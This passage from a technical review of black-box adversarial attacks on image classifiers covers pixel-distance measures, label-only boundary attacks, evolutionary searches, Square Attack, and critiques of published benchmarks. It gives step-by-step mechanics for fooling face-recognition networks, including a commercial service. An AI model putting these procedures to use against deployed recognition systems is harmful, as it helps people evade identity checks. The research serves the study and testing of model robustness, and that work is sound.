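Other attacks choose different objectives. *Attention-Guided Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Large-Scale Multiobjective Evolutionary Optimization* (2021) starts with three, including the true class's probability and the sparsity of the change, then simplifies the problem because two of them often improve together. In *Multi-objective differential evolution in the generation of adversarial examples*, Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2024) added multi-objective ranking to differential evolution, the method behind the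 one-pixel attack. Dong and colleagues describe a multi-objective attack on speech recognition that balances transcription errors against how similar the recording sounds to the original.

### Whether distance matches what people see

All these methods must measure how visible a change is, and most use a pixel distance. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, tested whether such distances match human perception. They recruited 68 online workers and kept the 42 who passed attention checks. Each participant saw pictures of a panda, a macaw and a cat, with ten kinds of change to each, and pressed a key to strengthen the change until they could just notice it.

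Two changes to an image can be equal by every distance in the family that includes L0, L2 and L-infinity, yet differ in how visible they are. Sen and colleagues changed 288 red values in the cat picture by equal amounts, either at random positions or on the cat's eyes. These distances depend only on how many values change and by how much, so they are the same for both versions. The median participant noticed the change on the eyes at 37 levels out of 255 and the scattered change at 62.

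The size of the altered area matters too. In the cat image, the median participant noticed a change to an 8-by-12-pixel block at 35 levels, but noticed a change to a 101-by-101-pixel block at only 12. GenAttack's limit on colour images is about 13 levels, so a change within that limit may still be visible. In the macaw image, people noticed the noise from a gradient-based attack at an L2 distance of about 1,050, but didn't notice a uniform change to every colour value until about 4,400.

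L3, which uses cubes and a cube root where L2 uses squares and a square root, came closest to human judgement, but even L3 didn't match it. These thresholds are stricter than an attacker would usually face, because participants could go back to the original at any time. The study also used only three pictures. Still, few researchers had better grounds for choosing a distance. Sen and colleagues found that half of 27 highly cited papers that used these distances chose them because earlier papers had used them.

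Some attacks take the position of a change into account. *Back in Black* describes one that avoids altering pixels near edges, where people notice changes more easily, and prefers changing a pixel's intensity to changing its colour. These preferences cover some of what pixel distances miss, but they wouldn't account for people's tendency to look at particular parts of an image, such as a cat's eyes.

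### Structural similarity

The structural similarity index, SSIM, compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images in small windows. Identical images score 1. For one window, the formula is:

SSIM = (2mm′ + 0.0001)(2c + 0.0009) ÷ [(m² + m′² + 0.0001)(v + v′ + 0.0009)]

Here m and m′ are the average values in the two windows, v and v′ are their variances, and c is their covariance, which measures how much the two patterns rise and fall together.

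Lightening the three-pixel image (0.20, 0.50, 0.90) by 0.10 gives (0.30, 0.60, 1.00), while raising the outer pixels and lowering the middle one by the same amount gives (0.30, 0.40, 1.00). The two changes have equal L0, L2 and L-infinity norms because each moves every pixel by 0.10. With the three pixels treated as one window, SSIM is 0.985 for the lightened image and 0.949 for the other, because lightening preserves the differences between pixels.

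SSIM can also rank attacks differently from pixel counts. On the network where SA-MOO reached 84.4%, it changed an average of 15 pixels, with an L2 distance of 8.00 and an SSIM of 0.95. GreedyFool, a white-box attack, changed almost every pixel but only slightly, with an L2 distance of 0.10 and an SSIM of 0.99. SA-MOO's images are far closer to the originals by L0, but GreedyFool's are closer by L2 and SSIM. GreedyFool succeeded on only 16.5% of images.

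L2 distance and SSIM can rank the same attacks differently. On a conventionally trained CIFAR-10 network, SA-MOO's average L2 distance was twice as large with conventional fronts as with the priority rule, but its SSIM was slightly higher (0.96 against 0.95). On large pictures, SSIM may miss glaring dots altogether, because it averages over many windows, most of them unchanged. SA-MOO altered about 113 pixels per picture on one ImageNet network and still had an SSIM of 0.99.

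Williams and Li treat a higher SSIM as a sign that an image looks more like the original, but don't report checking this with people. Sen and colleagues found that SSIM didn't match their participants' judgements, and neither did a distance based on a neural network's internal representation of the images. SSIM is useful as an additional check, especially for changes in brightness, but it can't replace a human test.

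### People as the fitness function

*Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar, 2019) uses human judgment to guide the search. In each round, a person sees a batch of adversarial candidates and picks those that look closest to the original. CMA-ES can produce the next batch from these choices because it needs only a selection of the best few candidates, not a numerical fitness for each. The attack uses the model's labels but not its scores, so visual closeness replaces the distance measure used in other label-only attacks.

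Salamati and colleagues needed to ask people only about ten questions per adversarial image in experiments on digits, CIFAR-10 objects and traffic signs. Different people made similar choices. These choices could differ from a ranking by L1 distance, the sum of the sizes of all the changes. The method also produced adversarial images that looked close to the originals against networks trained to resist small L-infinity changes.

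But picking the closest images in a batch doesn't show that any of them is close enough. If all the candidates look badly distorted, the person still has to choose some. The finished images need a separate test, ideally with people who took no part in the search.

That test could measure whether people notice the change or whether they still recognise the object, and the results may differ. For example, people can notice a filter on a photo of a cat and still recognise the cat. Fazlija, Zuehlke and colleagues (2025) argue that attacks without a distance limit need human evaluation, because nothing else guarantees that their images look authentic. Given Sen and colleagues' results, attacks with a distance limit also need it if researchers claim the changes are invisible.

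## Attacks that see only the predicted label

An attacker who sees only the predicted label can't compute any of the fitness measures described so far. Scoring candidates by whether they fool the model leaves them all tied until one succeeds.

Including the distance from the original doesn't help. Duwe, Münz and Hoos (2026), in *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks*, use a common form of this fitness function, in which lower is better:

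fitness = distance from the original + penalty if the label is still correct

While the model classifies every candidate correctly, they all get the same penalty, so the search ranks them only by their distance from the original. It then favours the closest candidates, which is the wrong direction for finding a misclassification. If the penalty is infinite, as in some attacks, all the candidates tie.

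### Starting from an image the model already gets wrong

Brendel and colleagues avoid this problem in their Boundary Attack by reversing the search. The attack starts from an image that the model already misclassifies and moves it towards the original, keeping the wrong label throughout. The starting image can be random noise or, in a targeted attack, a picture of the target class. Fitness is the distance from the original, which the attacker can calculate without a query, so the attacker queries the model only to check that the label is still wrong.

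Suppose a model labels a two-pixel image "cat" if its pixel values add up to less than 1, and "dog" otherwise. The original image is (0.20, 0.20), a cat, and the attack starts from (1.00, 0.20), which the model labels "dog".

Moving straight towards the original lowers the first value. The label stays "dog" until the image reaches (0.80, 0.20), on the boundary between the two classes, at an L2 distance of 0.60. Any further step in that direction produces a cat. But (0.80, 0.20) isn't the closest dog to the original. That is (0.50, 0.50), at a distance of 0.42, and the attack can get there only by moving along the boundary. Here are three random steps it might try from (0.80, 0.20):

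| New image | Label | Distance from the original | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.75, 0.28) | Dog | 0.56 | Accept |
| (0.75, 0.22) | Cat | 0.55 | Reject, because the label is correct |
| (0.85, 0.25) | Dog | 0.65 | Reject, because it is further away |

A real network's decision boundary is curved and has many thousands of dimensions, so a search that accepts only improvements can get stuck at a point that is closer to the original image than its neighbours are, but not the closest overall.

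These attacks start from an image that is already misclassified, so a plain success rate would always be 100%. Researchers instead compare how far the adversarial image is from the original after a fixed number of queries, or count an attack as successful only if that distance is below a threshold.

### Attacking face recognition with one parent and one child

In *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, Dong, Su and colleagues (2019) applied this idea to networks that decide whether two photos show the same person. (This is not the Dong of the 2026 survey of evolutionary methods.) A dodging attack tries to stop the network from matching two photos of one person, and an impersonation attack tries to make it match photos of two different people. Dodging starts from random noise, and impersonation starts from the target person's photo.

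The attack uses a version of CMA-ES that holds one candidate, the parent, and makes one child at a time:

1. It draws random noise on a grid of 45 by 45 points with three colour values each, or 6,075 numbers. The noise shrinks as the image approaches the original.
2. It keeps about 300 of these numbers and sets the rest to zero, favouring those that have helped before.
3. It enlarges the grid to the photo's 112 by 112 pixels and adds the noise to the parent, along with a small pull towards the original.
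4. It queries the model. The child replaces the parent only if the model still gets it wrong and it is closer to the original.

After each success, the attack increases the variance of the noise values that contributed, so it changes them more in later steps. This way of adjusting the variance comes from CMA-ES, and the rest of the method is a random search.

The pull towards the original is essential because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random step is almost always nearly at right angles to the line back to the original. If the remaining distance is 1 and the step has length 0.10, the new distance is √(1² + 0.10²), or about 1.005, so the image moves slightly further away. If the pull first shortens the distance by 1%, the new distance is √(0.99² + 0.10²), or about 0.995, so the image moves slightly closer. Dong and colleagues prove that without the pull, the number of tries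 per success grows at least as fast as the square of the number of values.

A pull that is too strong takes the child across the decision boundary, while one that is too weak wastes queries on tiny gains. The attack therefore adjusts the pull so that about one try in five succeeds. It strengthens the pull by 22% if 40% of recent tries succeeded, and weakens it by 18% if none did.

The table shows the dodging results on SphereFace, one of three networks tested, averaged over 500 pairs of photos. The figures are square roots of the mean square errors originally reported, on a scale of 255 brightness levels.

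| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary | 10.2 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Boundary Attack | 38.7 | 24.6 | 6.7 | 1.1 |
| Optimization attack | 27.9 | 13.7 | 9.2 | 2.1 |
| Label-only natural evolution strategies | 95.4 | 49.7 | 39.5 | 21.9 |

Dong and colleagues report that after 5,000 queries, their evolutionary attack's distortion is about 30 times smaller than the next best method's. That ratio compares squared errors, so the distance is about six times smaller. The evolutionary attack reduces distortion much faster than the Boundary Attack, but the Boundary Attack nearly matches it when given 100,000 queries.

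Natural evolution strategies do worst because they need about 25 queries to estimate one probability from labels and about 40 such estimates for each step, so each change to the image takes about 1,000 queries.

CMA-ES accounts for less than half of the evolutionary attack's advantage. Without the small grid, the learned variances or the selection of values, the distortion on SphereFace after 10,000 queries was 4.1 levels, compared with 6.7 for the Boundary Attack. Learning the variances lowered it to 4.0, and selecting values lowered it to 3.3. The full attack, which also searches on the small grid, reached 1.5. The small grid, which GenAttack also uses, therefore seems to help more than everything the attack learns during the search.

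Dong and colleagues also attacked Tencent's commercial face-matching service, using ten pairs of photos and up to 10,000 queries per pair. The service returned a similarity score, which they reduced to yes or no. The evolutionary attack needed 12.9 levels of distortion, compared with about 33 for both the Boundary Attack and the optimization attack. That was still many times the distortion needed on the laboratory networks, and ten pairs is a small sample.

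### EvolBA's population on the boundary

*EvolBA* (Tajima and Ono, 2024) uses a population instead of a single child. The 2026 survey by Dong and colleagues lists the method as EvoIBA and gives the same main components.

EvolBA changes all 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 colour image directly. Ordinary CMA-ES would need a table of almost 23 billion numbers to track how every pair of values varies together, so EvolBA uses Sep-CMA-ES, a version that stores only one variance per value.

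Each generation begins with an image on the decision boundary. The attack makes 117 noisy copies of it, queries the model with each, and averages the noise patterns into one direction, weighting each pattern by its fitness rank. Before averaging, it reverses any pattern that restored the correct label, on the assumption that the opposite change would keep the wrong one.

The attack then takes a step in this direction, halving the step until the resulting image has the wrong label. Next it does a binary search along the line from this image to the original, testing the midpoint, keeping the half that contains the boundary, and repeating this 26 times. If the image ends up further from the original than before, the attack halves the step and tries again, up to three times. If none of these tries gets closer, it keeps the old image.

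One generation costs at least 143 queries, so the budget of 30,000 pays for about 200 generations.

HopSkipJump, the main rival, works similarly but isn't usually called evolutionary. It queries noisy copies of an image near the boundary, uses their labels to estimate which direction leads away from the correct class, takes a step that way, and returns to the boundary by binary search. Tajima and Ono acknowledge the similarity. EvolBA adds the learned variances, a different weighting of the noise, and two uses of fractals, which are intricate patterns generated by simple formulas.

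One of these is the starting image. EvolBA can combine the original's broad shapes with a fractal's fine detail, removing more of the original's detail until the label changes. This exploits convolutional networks' sensitivity to fine detail and starts the search much closer to the original than random noise does. The other is a jump, which mixes fractal detail into the current image partway through, in case the search is stuck.

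Tajima and Ono tested the attacks on 50 images. The table gives the average L2 distance after 30,000 queries.

| Attack | VGG19 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvolBA, noise start | 3.09 | 3.52 | 1.85 | 3.08 |
| EvolBA, better of two fractal starts | 2.94 | 3.62 | 1.82 | 3.08 |
| EvolBA with a jump, better of two fractals | 3.07 | 3.51 | 1.79 | 2.95 |
| HopSkipJump | 3.28 | 3.07 | 31.48 | 3.37 |
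| Boundary Attack | 3.86 | 4.28 | 2.05 | 3.65 |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a distance of 3 spread evenly over the image changes each value by about two brightness levels.

EvolBA beat the Boundary Attack on every network, but its results against HopSkipJump are mixed. HopSkipJump won on ResNet-50, and after 10,000 queries it was also ahead on VGG19 and the transformer. HopSkipJump's result on Inception-v3 looks like a failed run, since the older and simpler Boundary Attack reached 2.05 on the same network. I would be wary of any average that includes it.

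The fractal start helped early on. After 2,000 queries on Inception-v3, the better fractal gave a distance of 12.15, compared with 21.54 from noise. By 30,000 queries the advantage had almost disappeared. The jump made a difference of at most 0.13, and choosing the better of two fractals for each network after seeing the results exaggerates its benefit. In Tajima and Ono's preliminary tests, apparently identical settings gave 2.19 in one experiment and 2.26 in another, so differences this small could be due to chance.

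### SparseEvo's mask of pixels

SparseEvo (2022) is designed to change as few pixels as possible. It starts with the original image and a second image that the model misclassifies, and evolves a binary mask that specifies which image each pixel comes from.

Suppose the original image is (0.20, 0.50, 0.90) and the starting image is (0.70, 0.10, 0.40). If 1 means "take this pixel from the starting image", the mask 101 produces (0.70, 0.50, 0.40), which changes two pixels. If the model still gets this image wrong, the mask is better than 111, which changes all three. A mask that restores the correct label is useless, however few pixels it changes. Combining 110 with 011 could give 010, which changes only one pixel.

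The mask simplifies the search because the attack never has to choose a colour. However, the altered pixels keep the starting image's colours, so the attack can shrink the altered area but cannot make the change fainter.

*SegPAR* (2026) contrasts SparseEvo with Pointwise, an older label-only attack that also starts from a misclassified image but restores it greedily. If Pointwise tested each value of a 224-by-224 image separately, one pass would take 150,528 queries. SparseEvo can restore many pixels at once with a new mask and test the result with one query. It also depends less on the order in which pixels are restored, because a greedy attack can restore a pixel that, if left changed, would have allowed it to restore several others later. According to *RLGPA* (2026), SparseEvo performs strongly on both convolutional networks and transformers.

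The mask doesn't suit attacks that cover part of a picture with a patch, because the patch has to be a connected region. *Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack* (2023) states that a mask can't define such a region. A mask can mark a solid square, but mutation flips individual pixels and can break the square up. The paper's own attack, DevoPatch, uses differential evolution on whole numbers instead.

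A model that labels every pixel of a scene, for example as road, car or pedestrian, raises another difficulty because there is no single label to keep wrong. *SegPAR* adapts SparseEvo and Pointwise to such models by counting an image as a success as long as a measure called the success ratio stays above a threshold. Both *SegPAR* and *RLGPA* use reinforcement learning for their own attacks, so not all of the newest work on sparse label-only attacks follows SparseEvo's approach.

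### A larger population in 2026

Duwe and colleagues returned to the problem of tied candidates with an attack called DACES. It uses CMA-ES with a population of 23 and starts from the original image, not a misclassified one. At first, it ignores the ranking and makes the noise stronger each generation until the model misclassifies at least one candidate. Ordinary selection then begins from a point much closer to the original image than random noise would be.

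DACES also saves queries by not testing every candidate. While the population is far from the boundary, it queries only the candidate closest to the original. If the model misclassifies that candidate, the attack treats the others as misclassified too. Once the closest candidate has crossed back into the correct class, DACES queries about 30% of the population, and when most of those tested have crossed, it queries the whole population. This allows 80% more generations for the same number of queries.

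Duwe and colleagues compared DACES with four other attacks, including the one that Dong and colleagues designed for faces, on 200 images per network. They scored each attack by the area under the curve of distance against queries. Dividing the area by the 30,000 queries allowed gives the approximate average distance during a run:

| Attack | ImageNet, seven networks | CIFAR-100, four networks |
|---|---|---|
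| DACES | 4.9 | 1.4 |
| HopSkipJump | 6.2 | 1.2 |
| One parent, one child (Dong and colleagues) | 8.5 | 3.0 |
| Triangle Attack | 8.6 | 2.8 |
| CGBA | 10.1 | 1.1 |

Triangle Attack and CGBA aren't evolutionary. They use geometric assumptions about the shape of the boundary.

DACES had the best average on ImageNet, but much of its lead came from three networks trained to resist attacks. On the four ordinary networks, its average was only about 5% lower than HopSkipJump's, and CGBA did far better than either on the vision transformer. The abstract's claim that DACES had the best average performance on ImageNet and CIFAR-100 is true only if the networks for the two datasets are pooled, because HopSkipJump and CGBA both did better on CIFAR-100 alone.

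The evidence for a larger population is also mixed. On CIFAR-100, the attack with one parent and one child beat DACES on all three convolutional networks, but it did so badly on the transformer that its average was poor.

A population does have a practical advantage because a graphics processor can test many candidates at once. On ImageNet, DACES took 25 seconds per image, compared with 301 for the one-child attack. The time saved is useful to someone testing their own network, but an attacker querying a remote service may be limited by the service's speed.

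Label-only attacks that don't use evolution have also kept improving. *ADBA* (2024) compares two directions by testing both at the same approximate distance, which avoids a full binary search for each. It reports beating four leading label-only attacks on six ImageNet models, so matching HopSkipJump (2020) is no longer a very demanding test.

### Evolving the attack program itself

Evolution can also search for the attack method. In *L-AutoDA*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write short programs for label-only attacks and kept the ones that worked best. GPT-3.5 wrote only the part of the attack that proposes the next image. Guo and colleagues supplied the loop around it, including the rule for accepting a new image and the adjustment of the step size.

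Each of the 20 generations had ten programs. For crossover, the language model was asked to combine two existing programs into a better one. For mutation, it made a small change to one program. A program's fitness was the average L2 distance it reached on eight CIFAR-10 images, with up to 8,000 queries per image. Testing all 200 programs could take 12.8 million queries, so the search is practical only on a model the attacker controls. The finished program can then attack other models.

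The best program combines a move towards the original image with random noise, much like the attacks people had already designed. Guo and colleagues tested it on 1,000 images and counted an attack as successful if the L2 distance was below 0.5.

| Attack | Success after 2,500 queries | After 5,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved program | 0% | 0.5% | 80.3% |
| Boundary Attack | 14.7% | 26.2% | 65.5% |
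| HopSkipJump | 9.2% | 16.1% | 24.6% |

The evolved program got the fewest images below a distance of 0.5 at the two smaller budgets and the most at the largest. This is consistent with its fitness function, which measured only the distance after 8,000 queries, so a program that made quick progress and then stalled would have scored badly. The evolved program had the lowest average distance at all three budgets, but it approached the original at a similar rate on nearly every image, so hardly any image got below 0.5 early.

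HopSkipJump's low score here is somewhat suspect. Its median distance was still 0.86 after 10,000 queries, whereas Duwe and colleagues' results imply an average of about 0.2 over a whole run on convolutional networks for CIFAR-100, whose images are the same size. The networks and query budgets differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that HopSkipJump performed well below its best.

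Guo and colleagues also don't compare evolution with asking GPT-3.5 for 200 separate programs and keeping the best. Some first-generation programs already beat HopSkipJump on the eight test images, so part of the result may come from the language model's knowledge of existing attacks and the loop it was given. Later generations improved on the first, but without that comparison it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from breeding programs and how much from making more attempts.

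## Evolution against simpler searches and defended models

An attack with a population of 50 uses 50 queries before it produces any children. Random search, which keeps one candidate, could use the same 50 queries to try 50 changes in a row, each building on the ones that have helped so far. The extra queries are therefore worthwhile only if the population avoids dead ends that would trap a single candidate, or if crossover combines useful parts of different candidates.

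Differential evolution was worth the extra work in the one-pixel attack, where it fooled up to 2.6 times as many ImageNet pictures as a one-candidate search. But a one-candidate search is much harder to beat when the attack may change every pixel.

### One candidate and random squares

The best-known example is the random search that Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Square Attack*. It needs score-based access. The version for an L-infinity limit, ε, starts by covering the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide. Within each stripe, every colour channel goes up or down by the full ε, at random. The attack then repeats three steps:

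1. It picks a square at a random position.
2. For each colour channel, it moves every value in the square to ε above the original or to ε below it, using the same direction across the whole square.
3. It queries the model and keeps the change only if the true class's margin over its strongest rival shrinks.

Suppose ε is 0.05 and a value that was 0.50 in the original image is now 0.55. To lower it, the attack subtracts 0.10, which gives 0.45. If the value were already 0.45, subtracting 0.10 would give 0.35, and projection would return it to 0.45, so it ends at the lower limit either way. Every value is therefore at one of its two limits, unless it is so close to black or white that the valid pixel range cuts the change short. The attack only has to find the right direction for each value, while GenAttack also searches all the sizes in between.

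The first squares cover 5% of the picture, or about 50 by 50 pixels on a 224-by-224 image. In a run of 10,000 queries, the attack halves this area eight times, ending with squares of three by three pixels. The first four halvings come after 10, 50, 200 and 1,000 rounds, and the rest come at longer intervals. Large squares make rapid progress at the start, and small ones can adjust details later without undoing much of that progress.

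Andriushchenko and colleagues chose squares because a uniform change affects a filter in a convolutional network's first layer most when it covers the filter completely, and a square completely covers the most filter positions for a given number of pixels. For example, if the attack may change 36 pixels and the filters are three by three, a six-by-six square completely covers 16 filter positions, a four-by-nine rectangle covers 14, and a three-by-twelve rectangle covers 10. If the 36 pixels are scattered, they may not completely cover any.

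They compared the attack with others on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, with a limit of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries per picture. The table lists the average number of queries, then the median, over successful attacks.

| Attack | Method | Inception-v3: failures | Queries | ResNet-50: failures | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | Random search | 0.3% | 197 / 24 | 0.0% | 73 / 11 |
| SignHunter | Estimates gradient signs | 1.0% | 471 / 95 | 0.1% | 129 / 39 |
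| CMA-ES | Evolution | 0.8% | 630 / 259 | 0.0% | 270 / 143 |
| Diagonal CMA-ES | Evolution | 2.3% | 424 / 20 | 1.2% | 417 / 20 |
| Bandits | Estimates gradients | 3.4% | 957 / 218 | 1.4% | 727 / 136 |

Square Attack needed the fewest queries on average on every network and never failed more often than a rival. Diagonal CMA-ES, which learns one variance per value, had a slightly lower median on Inception-v3, so it was about as fast on half the pictures. Its average was twice as high because it needed far more queries on the difficult ones. On a third network, VGG-16, Square Attack's median was a single query, so the opening stripes alone fooled the network on at least half the pictures.

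### The shapes matter more than the search

These results don't show that random search is better than evolution, because Square Attack also changes the image differently. The two CMA-ES attacks adjust square tiles on a fixed grid, while Square Attack can put a square anywhere. To measure how much the shapes matter, Andriushchenko and colleagues kept random search and varied the changes it made. All the versions below started from stripes and fooled ResNet-50 on every picture.

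| Pixels changed in each step | Direction of the change | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | Random for every value | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered | Same within each colour channel | 339 | 53 |
| Square | Random for every value | 153 | 15 |
| Rectangle | Same within each colour channel | 93 | 16 |
| Square | Same within each colour channel | 73 | 11 |

Random search averaged 401 queries when it changed scattered pixels, more than the 270 CMA-ES averaged on the same network. Changing uniform squares instead cut the average to 73 when the search started from stripes, and to 91 when it started from random noise.

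Roith and colleagues ran the opposite experiment, giving population-based methods square-shaped changes to search. In their first version, each candidate describes 50 squares by size and position, or 150 numbers in all. The attack draws the squares' colours at random at the outset and never changes them. In the second version, each candidate is a whole picture, and the attack mutates it by adding random squares, much as Square Attack does. These are the results on Inception-v3, with a limit of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries:

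| Search | Failures | Average queries, successes only | Average queries, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural evolution strategies, 50 fixed squares | 29.6% | 3,267 | 5,256 |
| Consensus-based optimization, 50 fixed squares | 20.9% | 380 | 2,388 |
| Consensus-based optimization, adding squares | 1.2% | 227 | 344 |
| Square Attack | 0.3% | 197 | – |

Consensus-based optimization failed on about a fifth of the pictures when it moved a set of 50 squares, and on about a hundredth when it added new squares instead. Roith and colleagues also cut the population from 50 to 10, which may explain part of the improvement. Even so, how an attack changes the picture seems to matter much more than how it chooses between changes. Moving a square alters the picture both where the square was and where it goes, while adding one alters only the area it covers. When squares are only moved, one with an unhelpful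 colour also keeps that colour for the whole run.

Even when both methods add random squares, a population of ten does slightly worse than Square Attack's single candidate, using 15 to 32% more queries per success on the three networks. The Square Attack figures are identical to those in its original paper, so Roith and colleagues probably copied them instead of rerunning the attack. The smallest gap, 15%, could come from a different sample of pictures, but there is no sign that the population helped.

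The ranking of population-based methods also depends on whether the attack is targeted. When Roith and colleagues searched for coarse noise that would fool Inception-v3, consensus-based optimization needed an average of 417 queries for an untargeted attack, and natural evolution strategies needed 1,388. In targeted attacks with up to 100,000 queries, consensus-based optimization averaged 14,478 queries and failed twice as often as natural evolution strategies, which averaged 10,164.

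### An evolutionary attack that uses squares

*An Evolutionary, Gradient-Free, Query-Efficient, Black-Box Algorithm for Generating Adversarial Instances* (Lapid, Haramaty and Sipper, 2022) reports the opposite result. Its QuEry Attack uses the stripes and squares from Square Attack and adds a population of 70. Each generation keeps the best candidate and replaces the other 69 with children, some of them mutated. Each parent is the fittest of 25 candidates drawn at random. Crossover lays out each parent's pixels in a row and swaps the stretch between two random points, and mutation adds a square.

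Lapid and colleagues tested 200 pictures per network and found that QuEry Attack beat Square Attack in most settings. Their results on an Inception-v3 network for CIFAR-10 look like a clear win, at least above the tightest limit:

| L-infinity limit, out of 255 | QuEry Attack: success | Median queries | Square Attack: success | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 100% | 1 | 89.5% | 5 |
| 18 | 100% | 2 | 92.5% | 17 |
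| 12 | 97.5% | 20 | 94.5% | 77 |
| 6 | 91.0% | 428 | 95.5% | 776 |

But Square Attack's success rate falls as the limit gets looser, when it should rise. Carlini and colleagues describe this pattern as a warning sign of a faulty test. On ImageNet, Square Attack failed on 4.5% of pictures against Inception-v3 at a limit of 12 levels, although Lapid and colleagues allowed up to 84,000 queries. In its original test, it failed on 0.3% with 10,000 queries at nearly the same limit. The version Lapid and colleagues ran, from a public software library, was probably not working as intended.

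Most of QuEry Attack's median query counts also provide little evidence about evolution. The first population contains 70 pictures with random stripes, so an attack that succeeds within 70 queries has succeeded before any selection, crossover or mutation. At limits of 12 levels and above, every ImageNet median was 22 or lower, so at least half the successes in those tests came from the initial random stripes. Lapid and colleagues acknowledge that the stripes sometimes succeed on their own and that a good starting point is very important.

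The most informative comparison is on ImageNet at a limit of six levels, where Square Attack's success rates look normal. QuEry Attack fooled the networks on 99.5 to 100% of pictures, with median query counts between 77 and 276. Square Attack fooled them on 99 to 100%, with medians between 86 and 263. With 200 pictures per network, these differences are too small to favor either attack, so QuEry Attack's population neither helped nor did much harm.

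### Whether local optima trap a single candidate

A population is most useful when a problem has many local optima, points that are better than everything nearby but worse than something further away. Zarzecki and Arabas (2026) argue in *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks* that attacks on images are such a problem. They attacked each image many times with a local search that raises randomly chosen colour values until the model mislabels the image, then lowers each altered value as far as it can while keeping the wrong label. Different runs produced different perturbations of different strengths, which they take as evidence of many local optima.

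This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the same thing would happen in a problem with only one optimum. Suppose a model makes an error once the changes to two pixels add up to 0.10. One run might change only the first pixel and end at (0.10, 0), while another ends at (0, 0.10). The local search changes one value at a time, so it stops at either point, where shrinking the one altered value would restore the correct label. But the smallest change by L2 distance is (0.05, 0.05), and either run could reach it by reducing the change to one pixel while increasing the change to the other, moving steadily closer to the original image.

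Attacks on neural networks probably have many local optima because the networks are so complicated. This need not matter for an untargeted attack, since any misclassification within the limit counts as a success. Square Attack's failure rate of 0.3% or less on ordinary networks suggests that a single candidate rarely gets stuck where large squares can't free it. A one-pixel attack has far fewer successful candidates to find, which may be why a population helped so much more there.

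Zarzecki and Arabas also compared a genetic algorithm, four kinds of differential evolution and two other population methods, the Grey Wolf Optimizer and INFO. The differential evolution variants JADE, SHADE and SADE adjust their own settings during the search. Each method had a population of 500 and ran for up to 500 generations, or 250,000 queries per attack. The fitness function rewarded a low probability for the true class and penalized the squared L2 distance. The table shows success rates on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity limit of 0.10, for three weights on that penalty.

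| Method | No penalty | Weight 1 | Weight 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 24.7% | 81.8% | 33.8% |
| Differential evolution | 28.6% | 49.4% | 48.1% |
| JADE | 27.3% | 53.3% | 44.2% |
| SHADE | 26.0% | 57.1% | 37.7% |
| SADE | 28.6% | 33.8% | 35.1% |
| Grey Wolf Optimizer | 1.3% | 64.9% | 64.9% |
| INFO | 26.0% | 23.4% | 20.8% |

The genetic algorithm was best with a weight of 1 but far behind the Grey Wolf Optimizer with a weight of 100. The results therefore don't show which method is best overall, although Zarzecki and Arabas describe the ranking as stable across datasets. The percentages rise in steps of 1.3 points, which suggests only 77 attacks per setting, so gaps of a few points aren't meaningful.

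The column without a penalty is stranger, because every successful attack in it first succeeded at exactly 1.0, whether that number counts queries or generations. The starting noise apparently fooled the network in these cases, and hundreds of generations of evolution added no further successes. Removing the penalty should make the task easier, so the program may have stopped these runs early.

The success rates are also low for such a large budget. GenAttack succeeded on 96.5% of CIFAR-10 pictures in the harder, targeted task, with half as much change allowed and at most 100,000 queries. Zarzecki and Arabas left every method at its library's default settings and let each search all 3,072 values directly. They didn't test Square Attack or any other random search, so their comparison can't show whether a population helps.

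### Unequal successes and unequal budgets

Average query counts can rank two attacks in the wrong order because they include only successful attempts. In a test on Inception-v3 with an L2 limit, SimBA, which changes the picture one wave pattern at a time, needed an average of 651 queries, while the L2 version of Square Attack needed 1,100. But SimBA failed on 35.5% of pictures and Square Attack on only 7.1%.

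Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore recalculated the average number of queries using only the images on which SimBA, Square Attack and Bandits had all succeeded. Square Attack's average, which had been almost twice SimBA's, fell to 352. SimBA's hardly changed, at 647, so Square Attack was almost twice as fast on these images.

Another solution is to average over all runs and count each failure as the full query budget. For consensus-based optimization with 50 fixed squares, this raises the average from 380 queries to 2,388. However, the result depends on the budget, since every failure would add ten times as much with a limit of 100,000 queries instead of 10,000.

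Results can also change when someone else runs the attack. SimBA's developers reported 97.8% success on ImageNet with an average of 1,283 queries. Roith and colleagues ran the published code and got 86.9% with an average of 2,112 queries, possibly because they attacked different pictures. Lapid and colleagues had trouble running a rival particle-swarm attack on their own networks, so they ran it on the networks it came with and printed the same figures in every network's row. Readers who skip the explanation would think the attack performed identically on three networks.

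### Why hiding the gradient doesn't stop these attacks

Reducing an image's bit depth is a simple way to mask gradients. With three bits, each colour value can take only eight levels, about 36 apart on a scale from 0 to 255, and the defence rounds every value to the nearest level before passing the image to the network. Raising a value by 0.001 almost never changes the rounded value, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and useless to an attacker.

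A search that makes larger changes still gets a signal. If pixel values are spread evenly, raising all of them by 12 levels pushes about a third across a rounding threshold, and each of those values jumps by 36 levels. This changes the model's scores, and selection can favour the pictures whose scores move in the right direction.

Alzantot and colleagues go too far when they claim that many attacks that estimate gradients can't work directly against a defence that includes a step without a gradient. An attacker can estimate a slope from input changes large enough to cross that step's thresholds, and the estimate may still point in a useful direction.

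Andriushchenko and colleagues' tests on an MNIST network with masked gradients also show that avoiding gradients does not guarantee a successful attack. The network's developers had trained it to resist L-infinity changes, and Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked it with an L2 limit of 2.5. The table shows how often the network still classified the digits correctly.

| Attack | Accuracy under attack |
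|---|---|
| White-box gradient attack, 1 start | 69.2% |
| White-box gradient attack, 100 starts | 36.0% |
| SignHunter | 94.9% |
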